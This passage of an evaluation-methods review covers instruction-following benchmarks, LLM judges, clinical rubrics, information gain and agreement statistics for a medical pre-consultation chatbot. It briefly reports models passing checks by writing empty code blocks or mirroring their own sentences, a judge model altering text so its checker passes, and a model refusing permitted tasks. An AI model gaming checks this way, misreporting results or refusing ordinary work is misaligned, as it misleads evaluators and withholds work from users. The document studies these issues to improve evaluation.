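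Most of the passes on a single constraint type can come from models exploiting the rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, searched all the passing responses in a benchmark of 36 constraint types for such exploits. One constraint requires code blocks, which are sections of a reply set apart for program code. In 82.4% of the passes, the model had written the opening and closing marks with nothing between them. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Another constraint requires a sequence of sentence lengths that is the same forwards and backwards, and in 19.4% of the passes the model had repeated its own sentences in reverse.

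Whether these are false passes depends on the definition, as with politeness and 요?. An empty block satisfies "include a code block" if the rule requires only the marks, but nobody who asks for a code block wants an empty one. Vasileva treats these cases as gaps in the specification.

### Judges on rules that code could check

Instead of writing checkers, an evaluator could ask a judge about every rule, including format constraints. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested how well this works. They built VIFBench, a set of 820 English texts, each with an instruction and labels for the constraints the text breaks. Every instruction combines two to ten constraints, including at least one that code can check, such as a word count or a required keyword, and at least one about tone or topic. Of the texts, 391 follow the whole instruction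 and 429 break at least one constraint.

Su and colleagues first used GPT-4.1 to check the texts, with two worked examples in the prompt. It passed 347 of the 429 texts that broke a constraint and failed only two of the 391 that didn't. Its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 47.7% for passing every text. It had particular trouble with word counts because it tended to estimate them instead of counting.

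They then tried four other methods with the same model. The last two use a logic solver to combine the verdicts on the separate constraints into a single verdict.

| Method | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole instruction | 347 | 2 | 57.4% |
| One judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 73.8% |
| Several judges in different roles, who debate | 117 | 60 | 78.4% |
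| A separate judgement on each constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.1% |
| The same, but with code wherever code can do the check | 23 | 18 | 95.0% |

The optimised prompt removed most false passes but added 171 false fails. Splitting the instruction helped more, and replacing judgements with code cut the remaining errors from 130 to 41.

GPT-4.1 wrote that code, with a new program for each constraint, and Su and colleagues attribute none of the 41 errors to a program that ran properly on the right text. All 23 false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text when giving it to the program, and the altered version met the constraints. An evaluator can prevent this by having the program read the stored output directly. Of the 18 false fails, 12 were wrong judgements about tone or topic, which didn't involve a program.

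A judge that passes nearly everything also hides differences between systems. Suppose one chatbot follows all its format rules on 95% of turns and another on 85%. At the error rates in the first row, the judge would report 98.6% and 96.7%, shrinking a ten-point gap to less than two points.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably count better. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 79.6% as a plain judge. The texts were also hard cases, since many of those that broke a word limit had the right tone and topic. Even so, there is little reason to use a judge to check whether a list has five items.

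The opposite mistake is to use code where judgement is needed. When Su and colleagues ran their method with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, it misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. To test whether a text was about education, for example, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education".

### Unfamiliar rules and reworded prompts

Even with perfect checkers, a benchmark score can mislead if the model has practised the rules in the test. By mid-2025, small models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore wrote 58 new constraint types, each with a program to check it. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. They added these constraints to unpublished requests from real chatbot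 users, and people checked that each pairing made sense. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on the resulting 300-prompt benchmark, IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted IFEval, meaning that they had learned its 25 types of instruction rather than a general ability to follow such rules. The gap in scores doesn't prove this, because IFBench's designers also aimed to include difficult constraints, so a model with no exposure to either benchmark might still do worse on IFBench.

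Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 29 constraint types that appear in neither benchmark, using the programs' results as the reward. They then added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types to the training. Scores on IFEval were highest with the full set, while scores on IFBench changed much less. In another experiment, they changed only the numbers in the constraints. For instance, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the same range as the test.

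Some of the skill does transfer. Training on a broad mixture raised one version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But the gap between the two scores shrank only from 56 points to 48. A developer choosing a model for the pre-consultation chatbot therefore can't rely on IFEval scores, even though the chatbot's rules resemble IFEval's. Running the chatbot's own checkers on a few hundred of its turns would be more informative.

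In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept IFEval's rules and varied the prompts. They had a language model write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, making groups of ten with the original. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a requirement that the programs don't check, and three change the task or a number in the rule, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

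Their metric, *reliable@k*, counts a group only if the model passes all $k$ prompts in it. With $s_{gj} = 1$ if the reply to prompt $j$ in group $g$ passes and $0$ if it fails, the score over $G$ groups is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{gj}.$$

The formula has the same form as the FCSR but multiplies over prompts instead of rules. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups. The model rankings also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

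Part of GPT-5's drop would occur even if wording made no difference, because a model that sometimes fails is more likely to fail at least once in ten attempts than in one. Dong and colleagues measured this effect by giving four models each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts on a single attempt and 85.6% on all ten attempts. It passed all ten variants in 71.0% of the groups, so most of its drop came from the changes to the prompts.

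"Reworded prompts" describes those changes only loosely. GPT-5 scored 90.4% on groups made up of the original prompt and its three rewordings, 86.5% when the three variants added requirements instead, and 88.7% when they changed the rules or task. The lower scores may simply mean that those variants are harder.

The original prompts also had faults. Dong and colleagues used a language model to look for prompts that didn't match their scoring code. Many of the IFEval prompts it flagged were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before running their experiments. A model can fail because the prompt is faulty, and auditing only the scoring programs won't reveal this.

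The chatbot's instructions stay the same from turn to turn, but patients describe the same symptom in many ways. An evaluator could adapt reliable@k by running one case ten times, wording the patient's answers differently each time, and counting the case as a pass only if every chatbot turn in all ten runs follows the instructions.

### Many rules at once

Vasileva's benchmark measures how well models follow instructions as the number of constraints grows. Each prompt has between 1 and 12 constraints, such as including certain words or making every sentence longer than the last. Software rejects combinations that no text could satisfy. It also draws word limits and other settings from the same ranges for every prompt, so that the individual constraints don't get harder as their number increases. The study covers 15 models and 369,753 individual checks.

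With one constraint, the models passed 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met each constraint about 41% of the time and all eight in only 5.7% of replies. Four of the models show how much the decline varies:

| Model | 1 constraint | 5 | 8 | 12 | Fewest constraints at which under half of replies meet all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
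| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 80.2% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 51.0% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

The percentages are the share of individual constraints met. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones here, so the percentages are probably out of date.

The pass rates also don't transfer to the chatbot's six rules, which are much easier than most of Vasileva's. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 87.4% of the time when it was one of eight or more. The drop was much larger for writing an exact number of sentences, which models did almost every time when it was the only constraint but only 54% of the time over the whole benchmark. The chatbot's developers could test whether their rules interfere with each other by removing one at a time and checking whether compliance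 with the others improves.

Vasileva found little sign that particular pairs of constraints interfere with each other. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. Most of the exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, failures on the acrostic and sentence-count constraints had a correlation of 0.50. An acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, fixes the number of sentences, so a reply with one sentence too few fails both constraints.

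Some prompts contain real contradictions, so a model has to break one of the rules. Vasileva wrote 444 such prompts to see which rule models would break. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word containing it, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter.

#### Which text the program scores

Vasileva asked the models to put their answers between two tags and scored only the text inside them. If a reply had several pairs of tags, the program used the last pair. If the closing tag was missing, it scored everything after the opening tag, and if there were no tags, it scored the whole reply. It removed bold, italics and headings before checking, but kept bullets, tables and code blocks.

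These rules affect some models much more than others. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them only 47% of the time. When a reply had no tags, the program scored all of it, including any notes the model wrote to itself. A model can therefore fail because of its notes even if its answer follows the rule, for example by writing "no letter k" before answering a prompt that bans the letter "k".

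Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures on banned letters by cause. In 4,022, the model tried to write the text and used the letter. In 210 it restated the rule, and in 989 it refused the task and used the letter while explaining why. The other 46 were artefacts of how the program treated capital letters. Refusals account for 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, so its score on this constraint mostly reflects how often it refused.

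The limit on reply length mattered even more. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised the limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. At the lower limit, it had used up its tokens on reasoning before it finished its answer. Because this one setting can move a model eight places, the ranking is a poor guide to which model follows rules best, unless the product will run with the same setting.

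CAPITU's strict scoring leaves headings in the replies, which causes scoring problems. One prompt asks for exactly eight lines and an acrostic on *céu* ("sky"). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a heading and seven lines. One program counted the heading as a line and passed the reply, while another failed the acrostic because the reply began with the "#" that marks a heading. Across the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.5% under strict scoring and 84.0% under loose scoring. Sabiá-4, a model for Portuguese, scored 84.5% under both.

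#### Later turns and second attempts

In a consultation, the model also has to keep following its rules as the conversation grows. CAPITU includes 100 three-turn conversations, and each turn adds one rule and repeats the earlier ones. Qwen3-235B, without its reasoning mode, followed all the current rules in 94% of first turns and 68% of third turns. GPT-5-mini fell only from 100% to 98%. The conversation and the list of rules grow together, so these results can't separate their effects. The chatbot's rules stay fixed, so plotting its FCSR by turn number would isolate the effect of conversation length.

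Since format checks take little compute, a developer can also run them before the patient sees a reply and ask the model to try again if it fails. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, overtook Llama 3.3 70B on reliable@10 when a program could choose the best of three replies to each prompt. Vasileva's results are less encouraging. With five attempts per prompt, the share of fully compliant replies rose by at most 22 to 24 points in three models, whereas independent attempts would have added more than 50. The models changed the wording almost every time but tended to repeat the same failure.

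Retrying also changes which checker errors matter. A false fail leads only to another attempt, but a turn that wrongly passes goes straight to the patient. If the system retries until a turn passes, every violation that reaches the patient is a false pass.

### Full marks for a useless reply

All these scores measure compliance with stated rules. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel could write the word "summary" 80 times and pass. After Pyatkin and colleagues' training, some replies also met the constraints without answering the request.

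CAPITU uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge to rate each text's coherence, which is meant to catch such replies. All 18 models had average ratings between 91% and 99%. The texts may have been good, or the judge's scoring may be too lenient to separate good texts from mediocre ones. Bonás and colleagues raise the second possibility, and they didn't compare the judge's ratings with people's.

Coherence wouldn't be enough for the chatbot anyway, since the repeated question about when the cough started is perfectly coherent.

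## What clinical utility means and how a judge is asked to score it

Lim and colleagues ask their judge about something more specific than coherence: whether a question draws out new information relevant to the diagnosis.

Clinicians reviewing an output may say it has "clinical utility" if it is relevant to the case and they could act on it. In medicine more broadly, a tool has clinical utility if using it improves care. Park, Pillai and colleagues (2024) take this broader view in *Assessing the research landscape and clinical utility of large language models*. They reviewed 55 studies on using language models to write patient notes, guide patients through the health system and support clinical decisions, and found no standard way to evaluate how effective or feasible these uses are.

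A score on a single output can measure whether clinicians find it relevant and usable. It can also estimate whether a question will produce new information, although that depends on an answer the patient hasn't given yet. But it can't show whether care improved, because that depends on what the doctor does with the answers and how patients would have fared without the chatbot. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to choose questions for patients. They expect that fully validating it would take prospective studies or randomised trials.

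The following turn shows how the scoring methods differ. A 58-year-old man has had a burning pain behind his breastbone for two hours, and he has already told the chatbot where it is and when it started. Suppose there are two plausible causes: acid reflux, which is unpleasant, and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that can kill him. The chatbot writes:

```yaml
question: "식사 후에 통증이 더 심해지나요?"
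options:
  - "예"
  - "아니요"
```

The question is "Does the pain get worse after meals?", and the options are "yes" and "no". The turn meets all five format constraints.

### The true-or-false prompt

The judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which is also one of the chatbots it scores. Lim and colleagues chose it mainly for its results on Korean medical exam questions, which test medical knowledge more than the ability to recognise a good question.

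The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge of an AI assistant playing a doctor in a pre-consultation. It includes the conversation, the new turn and one criterion, which is whether the question "effectively elicits new information necessary for patient diagnosis". The judge must briefly explain its decision before giving a verdict.

"Necessary" is stricter than "relevant", the word in their definition of clinical utility. A question about night sweats is relevant to tuberculosis, but a laboratory can find the bacteria without the answer, so a judge that took the prompt literally could fail a good question. The prompt also doesn't define what counts as new. In explaining their example of a failing turn, Lim and colleagues count a question as unproductive if the answer "can be inferred from a previous turn", but they don't tell the judge this. The prompt has no separate place for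 the case summary, so unless the history includes it, a question about the patient's age will look new even though the chatbot already has the answer.

The judge doesn't have to consider whether the question is safe, whether something else is more urgent, or whether a better question was available, although the chatbot is instructed to ask the "optimal" one. The judge sees the answer options, but the criterion mentions only the question. In one published example of a passing turn, the chatbot asks a patient with a headache whether anything changed beforehand, such as stress, lack of sleep or diet. The only options are "Yes, there were" and "No, there were not", so if the patient chooses yes, the doctor still doesn't know what changed.

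The question about meals would very probably pass too, because it is new and the answer is relevant to reflux. But if the man hasn't eaten since the pain began, neither option is true for him. A doctor might also want to ask about signs of a heart attack first. The prompt gives the judge no reason to fail the turn for either problem.

A prompt this narrow does have the advantage of targeting repetition, the failure that Lim and colleagues were studying, and physicians can easily answer the same true-or-false question to check the judge.

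### Clinicians' ratings

Clinicians can rate an output on several criteria, including ones the judge's prompt leaves out. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, use three:

- Factuality: the output is accurate and consistent with established medical knowledge.
- Clinical relevance: it is meaningful in a clinical context and helps clinicians make informed decisions.
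- Conciseness: it gives the necessary information clearly, without extra words or jargon.

They separate relevance from factuality because a correct statement can be clinically useless.

In CLEVER, doctors compare outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Instead of giving numerical scores, they choose one output for each criterion, or "neutral", or "none" if no output is good enough. On summaries of clinical texts, the doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o for relevance, by 48% to 25%. John Snow Labs trained the medical model and also ran the study. The paper describes the doctors as externally hired in one place and as the company's employees in another, so it is unclear how independent they were.

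These criteria fit summaries better than questions. The question about meals hardly states anything that could be false, so factuality barely applies. Judging preference also requires a second question for comparison.

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, turned to clinicians' ratings after automated metrics failed. At Lausanne University Hospital, they had six models propose diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology cases, and tried to score the answers by similarity to clinicians' reports. But the models structured their answers differently, and the clinicians wrote tersely, with many local abbreviations, so two texts could agree while sharing few words. The same metrics would work badly for the chatbot, because a good question can differ completely from the one a doctor asked.

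Three clinicians then rated every output from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied) on seven criteria. They gave the diagnosis and the treatment separate scores for accuracy and safety. They also scored the relevance of any further tests the model suggested, the logic of its reasoning, and the structure of the answer. No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. Ten cases alone required 1,260 ratings, which is too much work to repeat each time a developer changes a prompt.

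Some scales measure something closer to what the chatbot does. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, a study of simulated Malay consultations, gives the simulated doctor's questions a single score from 1 to 5, based partly on whether they draw out enough relevant information. *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes* rates history taking separately, with criteria based partly on a form for assessing trainee doctors, but it rates whole dialogues. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, separately rates how likely an answer is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

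Separate ratings are more informative than one overall score. A clinician might give the question about meals 5 for clarity, 4 for relevance and 2 for safety. The average of 3.7 looks acceptable, but a developer who saw only the average would miss the low safety rating.

### Rubrics for individual cases

With a rating scale, each clinician decides what makes an answer relevant for a given patient. If physicians instead write these criteria in advance as a rubric for the case, a judge can apply them to any number of outputs.

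HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has physician-written rubrics for thousands of health conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the criteria cover matters such as accuracy, following instructions and "appropriate escalation", which includes telling a patient to seek urgent care. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and negative points are for things a reply shouldn't do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points for those it meets are added up and divided by the total of the positive points. If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

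$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}.$$

Here is a small rubric of this kind for the man with chest pain. It scores the question about meals and a repeated question, "When did the pain start?", whose answer options cover every possible time.

| Criterion | Points | Question about meals | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a warning sign of a heart attack | +10 | No | No |
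| Asks for relevant information the patient hasn't given | +5 | Yes | No |
| Offers an option that is true for this patient | +3 | No | Yes |
| Asks for something the patient has already said | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 5/18 = 28% | (3 − 8)/18 = −28% |

Benchmarks treat negative scores differently. HealthBench averages the scores first and raises the average to zero if it is negative, so these two turns together would get 0%. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) raise each negative score to zero before averaging, so the same turns would get 14%. Under the second method, a harmful reply lowers the average no more than a useless one does.

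The weights also matter. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 2,500 Chinese cases 30 equally weighted criteria. If the four criteria above counted equally, with the last one reworded as "doesn't repeat a question", the question about meals would meet two of them and score 50%. Missing the sign of a heart attack would then matter no more than missing an answer option. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how serious an error is, and leave weighting to future work.

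They also give no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. They chose this threshold because physicians' own answers met 10.19 on average. Since physicians missed about two thirds of the criteria, a low score on such a rubric doesn't necessarily mean an answer is bad.

#### Writing and testing a rubric

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases to score clinical notes that an AI system writes from recorded consultations. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, and picked the best and the worst, then wrote the criteria and gave each a positive weight. Every rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating what was already in the patient's chart.

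A language model then scored the best and worst notes three times each. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The test is worth running because so many rubrics failed it, but passing is fairly weak evidence of quality. The clinicians had already seen both notes, so they could write criteria that fitted the differences between those two and missed other kinds of error.

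Other benchmarks need less of physicians' time. *LiveMedBench* uses a program to turn physicians' replies into criteria, and adds or deducts 10 points for details on which a patient's life may depend. In *MedRealMM*, physicians approve a rubric for the next reply in a consultation. HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, uses physicians' rubrics for 525 cases in which the user is a clinician. It adjusts scores for length because length can influence automated evaluations, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

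These benchmarks stop each conversation at a fixed point and score only the next reply. Lim and colleagues instead let every chatbot conduct its own consultation with a simulated patient. The consultations may all differ by the tenth turn, so nobody can write a rubric for that turn in advance. A developer could solve this by saving a few hundred partial consultations, having physicians write a rubric for the next turn of each, and testing every version of the chatbot on the same set.

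### Expected information gain

Instead of asking for a judgement, an evaluator can calculate how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If disease $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. It is 0 when the diagnosis is certain and 1 when two diseases are equally likely. As Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains, it can be thought of as the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the disease.

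The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, where each possible answer $a$ counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\text{EIG} = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_a P(a)\,H_{\text{after } a}.$$

*MedKGI* (2025), a system for medical questioning, uses this formula to choose which symptom to ask about next.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man with chest pain is equally likely to have reflux or acute coronary syndrome, and that 90% of patients with reflux but only 20% of those with acute coronary syndrome would say meals make the pain worse. The entropy before the question is 1 bit.

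- The probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. After a yes, the probability of reflux is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the entropy is 0.684 bits.
- The probability of a no is 0.45. After a no, the probability of reflux is 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, and the entropy is 0.503 bits.

The gain is therefore 1 − (0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503) = 0.397, or about 0.40 bits.

Asking the same question again gives almost no new information, because a patient who has just said yes will say yes again whichever disease he has. The calculation reflects this only if it takes the first answer into account. A program that treated the repeat as independent evidence, and used 90% and 20% again, would count another 0.26 bits.

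CaRDI, the questioning system in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), avoids repeating questions by recording which symptoms it has asked about and choosing only from the rest. The pre-consultation chatbot writes its questions in free text, so detecting a reworded repeat would still require a judge.

#### Where the probabilities come from

The formula requires the probability of each disease and, for every disease, the probability of each answer given everything the patient has already said. Nobody has these figures for most questions a chatbot might write. CaRDI estimates these probabilities by counting cases in a large set of patient records and, to simplify the problem, assumes that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known.

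MedClarify instead uses a language model's stated confidence in each diagnosis. That confidence can be badly wrong. When the model asked follow-up questions without MedClarify's method, Wong and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. MedClarify reduced the gap to 0.16. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) also points out that choosing tests by entropy can favour those that preserve a confident belief over those that challenge it, even if the belief is wrong.

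Rough probabilities can still help to choose between questions. MedClarify reached the correct final diagnosis 5.7 percentage points more often than the same model did when it asked follow-up questions without a selection method. But to pass or fail a single question, an evaluator would need to set a minimum gain, and errors in the probabilities could easily move a question above or below that minimum.

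#### Why it ignores the seriousness of a disease

Entropy depends only on probabilities. In Benish's example, a patient has a 50% chance of survival, and learning that the patient has died provides one bit of information, the same as learning that a coin came up heads.

The objection is old. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* describes a 1990 complaint by Asch and colleagues that entropy doesn't change when a test result raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 90%, though the patient's situation has changed completely. Diamond harshly criticised their paper. *Relative entropy* does reflect this change, at about 2.5 bits, but it also doesn't account for how serious the disease is.

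For the man with chest pain, the chatbot could have asked "Does the pain spread to your arm or jaw?" Suppose that 90% of patients with acute coronary syndrome and 20% of those with reflux would say yes. These are the same percentages as before with the diseases swapped, so the gain is again 0.40 bits. Suppose also that the doctor accepts the likelier diagnosis after the answer. With the question about meals, the doctor misses the 20% of coronary patients who say yes, or 10 in every 100 patients overall. The question about the arm and jaw halves this to 5 in every 100, because the doctor misses only the 10% of coronary patients who say no. Both questions still lead to 15 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients in total.

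CaRDI takes this into account by choosing questions according to a *clinical loss*, which rises when the leading diagnosis is wrong or when the final list omits other plausible diseases, especially severe ones. Somebody still has to decide how much worse it is to miss one disease than another. Choosing questions by this loss instead of entropy reduced the loss by 21.5%, though some reduction is unsurprising because the questions were chosen to lower it. More tellingly, when Zhou and colleagues removed risk-guided planning from CaRDI, its leading diagnosis was right about as often (96.6%, compared with 96.4% before), but its rate of omitting severe diseases rose from 29.9% to 39.0%.

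### The same two questions under each method

The table compares the two questions for the man with chest pain. The judge's verdicts and the clinicians' opinions are plausible guesses, and the other figures follow from the invented rubric and probabilities above.

| Method | "Does the pain get worse after meals?" | "Does the pain spread to your arm or jaw?" |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false judge | True | True |
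| Expected information gain | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Missed coronary cases per 100 patients | 10 | 5 |
| Clinicians' preference for relevance | Not preferred | Preferred |
| Clinician's safety rating, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted rubric | 28% | 100% |
| Rubric with equal weights | 50% | 100% |

The true-or-false judge and the expected information gain can both identify a repeated question, but neither distinguishes between these two new ones. The rubric does, mainly because its author thought to include a criterion for asking about a heart attack and gave it the most points.

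## How far judges agree with physicians

A judge's verdicts on clinical utility are useful only if physicians would mostly give the same ones. Researchers test this by having physicians independently score some of the same outputs, then measuring how often the verdicts match. The same verdicts can look excellent or almost worthless depending on which measure of agreement researchers use.

### Measures of agreement

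*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a physician and a judge each pass 95 of 100 turns and agree on 92 of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 91 | 4 |
| Physician fails | 4 | 1 |

Almost all of this agreement would occur by chance. If the judge had picked its five fails at random, the two would still agree on about 90.5 turns in 100, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

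$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every turn would agree with this physician 95% of the time, which is higher than 92%, but its kappa would be 0.

*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The F1 for "pass" is twice the number of turns that both raters pass, divided by the two raters' combined number of passes, which here is 182/190 = 0.96. The F1 for "fail", calculated the same way, is 2/10 = 0.20, so macro F1 is 0.58. Two raters who pass the same share of turns would get about 0.5 by chance.

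Some studies use agreement measures that are less sensitive to rare verdicts. The *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) is $2p_o - 1$. *Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of passes. The table compares the example above with one in which each rater passes only 50 turns and the two still agree on 92.

| Measure | Each rater passes 95% | Each rater passes 50% |
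|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The low kappa in the first column is reasonable, even though the raters disagree on eight turns in both cases, because a developer mainly wants a judge to find the bad turns, and this one found only one of the physician's five. The pass rate also hides the problem, because both raters put it at 95%. Readers can calculate all five measures from the four counts in the first table, so a study that publishes the counts is much easier to interpret than one that publishes a single coefficient.

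The effect also occurs in real data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers from five language models to German medical questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 compared with 0.66), because so few of its answers were correct that two physicians would often both mark one wrong by chance.

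### The check on the pre-consultation judge

Lim and colleagues had two medical experts score 240 samples from their evaluation using the judge's criteria. They report a kappa of 0.8091 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8129, and conclude that the judge is reliable for this task.

It isn't clear which raters the kappa compares. The paper introduces it as "inter-rater agreement" right after describing the two experts, so it probably measures their agreement with each other. That would show that the question is clear enough for two experts to answer alike, but it wouldn't measure how well the judge agrees with them. The paper describes the Spearman correlation as comparing human and model assessments, but its limitations section leaves a systematic analysis of that correlation to future work.

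When every verdict is true or false, the Spearman correlation can't be smaller than a positive kappa, and the two are equal if both raters pass the same share of turns. We would therefore expect values as close as 0.8091 and 0.8129 from a single pair of raters whose pass rates differ slightly. So the kappa may well compare the judge with the experts, although two different comparisons could also produce similar values by coincidence. Lim and colleagues also don't explain how they merged two experts' verdicts into one human assessment.

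If the favourable reading is right and each rater passed about 85% of the samples, a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to raw agreement of about 95%, or 12 disagreements in 240. If half of these were false passes, the judge passed 6 of the 36 samples that the experts failed, or one in six. With so few fails, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. Lim and colleagues call their result "almost perfect", following a common scale on which that label starts at 0.81.

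A single kappa also combines performance on two skills, spotting repeated questions and deciding whether new ones matter for the diagnosis. The judge could be good at one and poor at the other. A better check would take extra samples from late in long consultations, where repetition is most common, and report the four counts comparing the judge with each expert.

### Larger comparisons from 2026

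Several studies from 2026 checked judges on far more verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians apply the ClinConsensus rubrics to the same answers. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, a benchmark in which a model helps a physician by searching patient records and questioning a simulated patient. The table also covers *MedRealMM*, the benchmark of Chinese online consultations, and the German study.

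| Study | Human raters | What they scored | Agreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 90 physicians in one group, 45 in the other | 82,500 yes-or-no criteria per group, on answers from 11 models | Macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.83 for three judges |
| Du and colleagues | Eight annotators with a background in AI research | 3,864 rubric items, on answers from one model | Raw agreement of 95.4% for one judge |
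| *MedRealMM* | A panel of physicians | 1,797 criteria in 200 cases, on answers from one model | AC1 from 0.81 to 0.83 for three judges |
| Philipp and colleagues | Ten physicians | Five models' short answers to 200 questions | Kappa from 0.33 to 0.69 for nine judges |

The last column can't rank the studies, because each uses a different measure.

The highest figure, 95.4%, comes from PhysAssistBench, where Du and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with researchers in clinical AI and language processing rather than with physicians. A physician reviewed the benchmark for realism. The model they tested met roughly 70% of the rubric items, and at that rate 95.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89, so the agreement isn't just an effect of nearly everything passing. The judge also had the correct values from the patient's record, and the same researchers had earlier checked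 and corrected the rubric items. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can apply an explicit checklist as its editors intended.

Agreement was lowest on items about whether the reply took earlier turns into account, at 93.6% in English and 91.1% in Chinese. Of the four item categories, this one is the closest to recognising a repeated question. It is also the smallest, with 248 items, so the difference may be noise.

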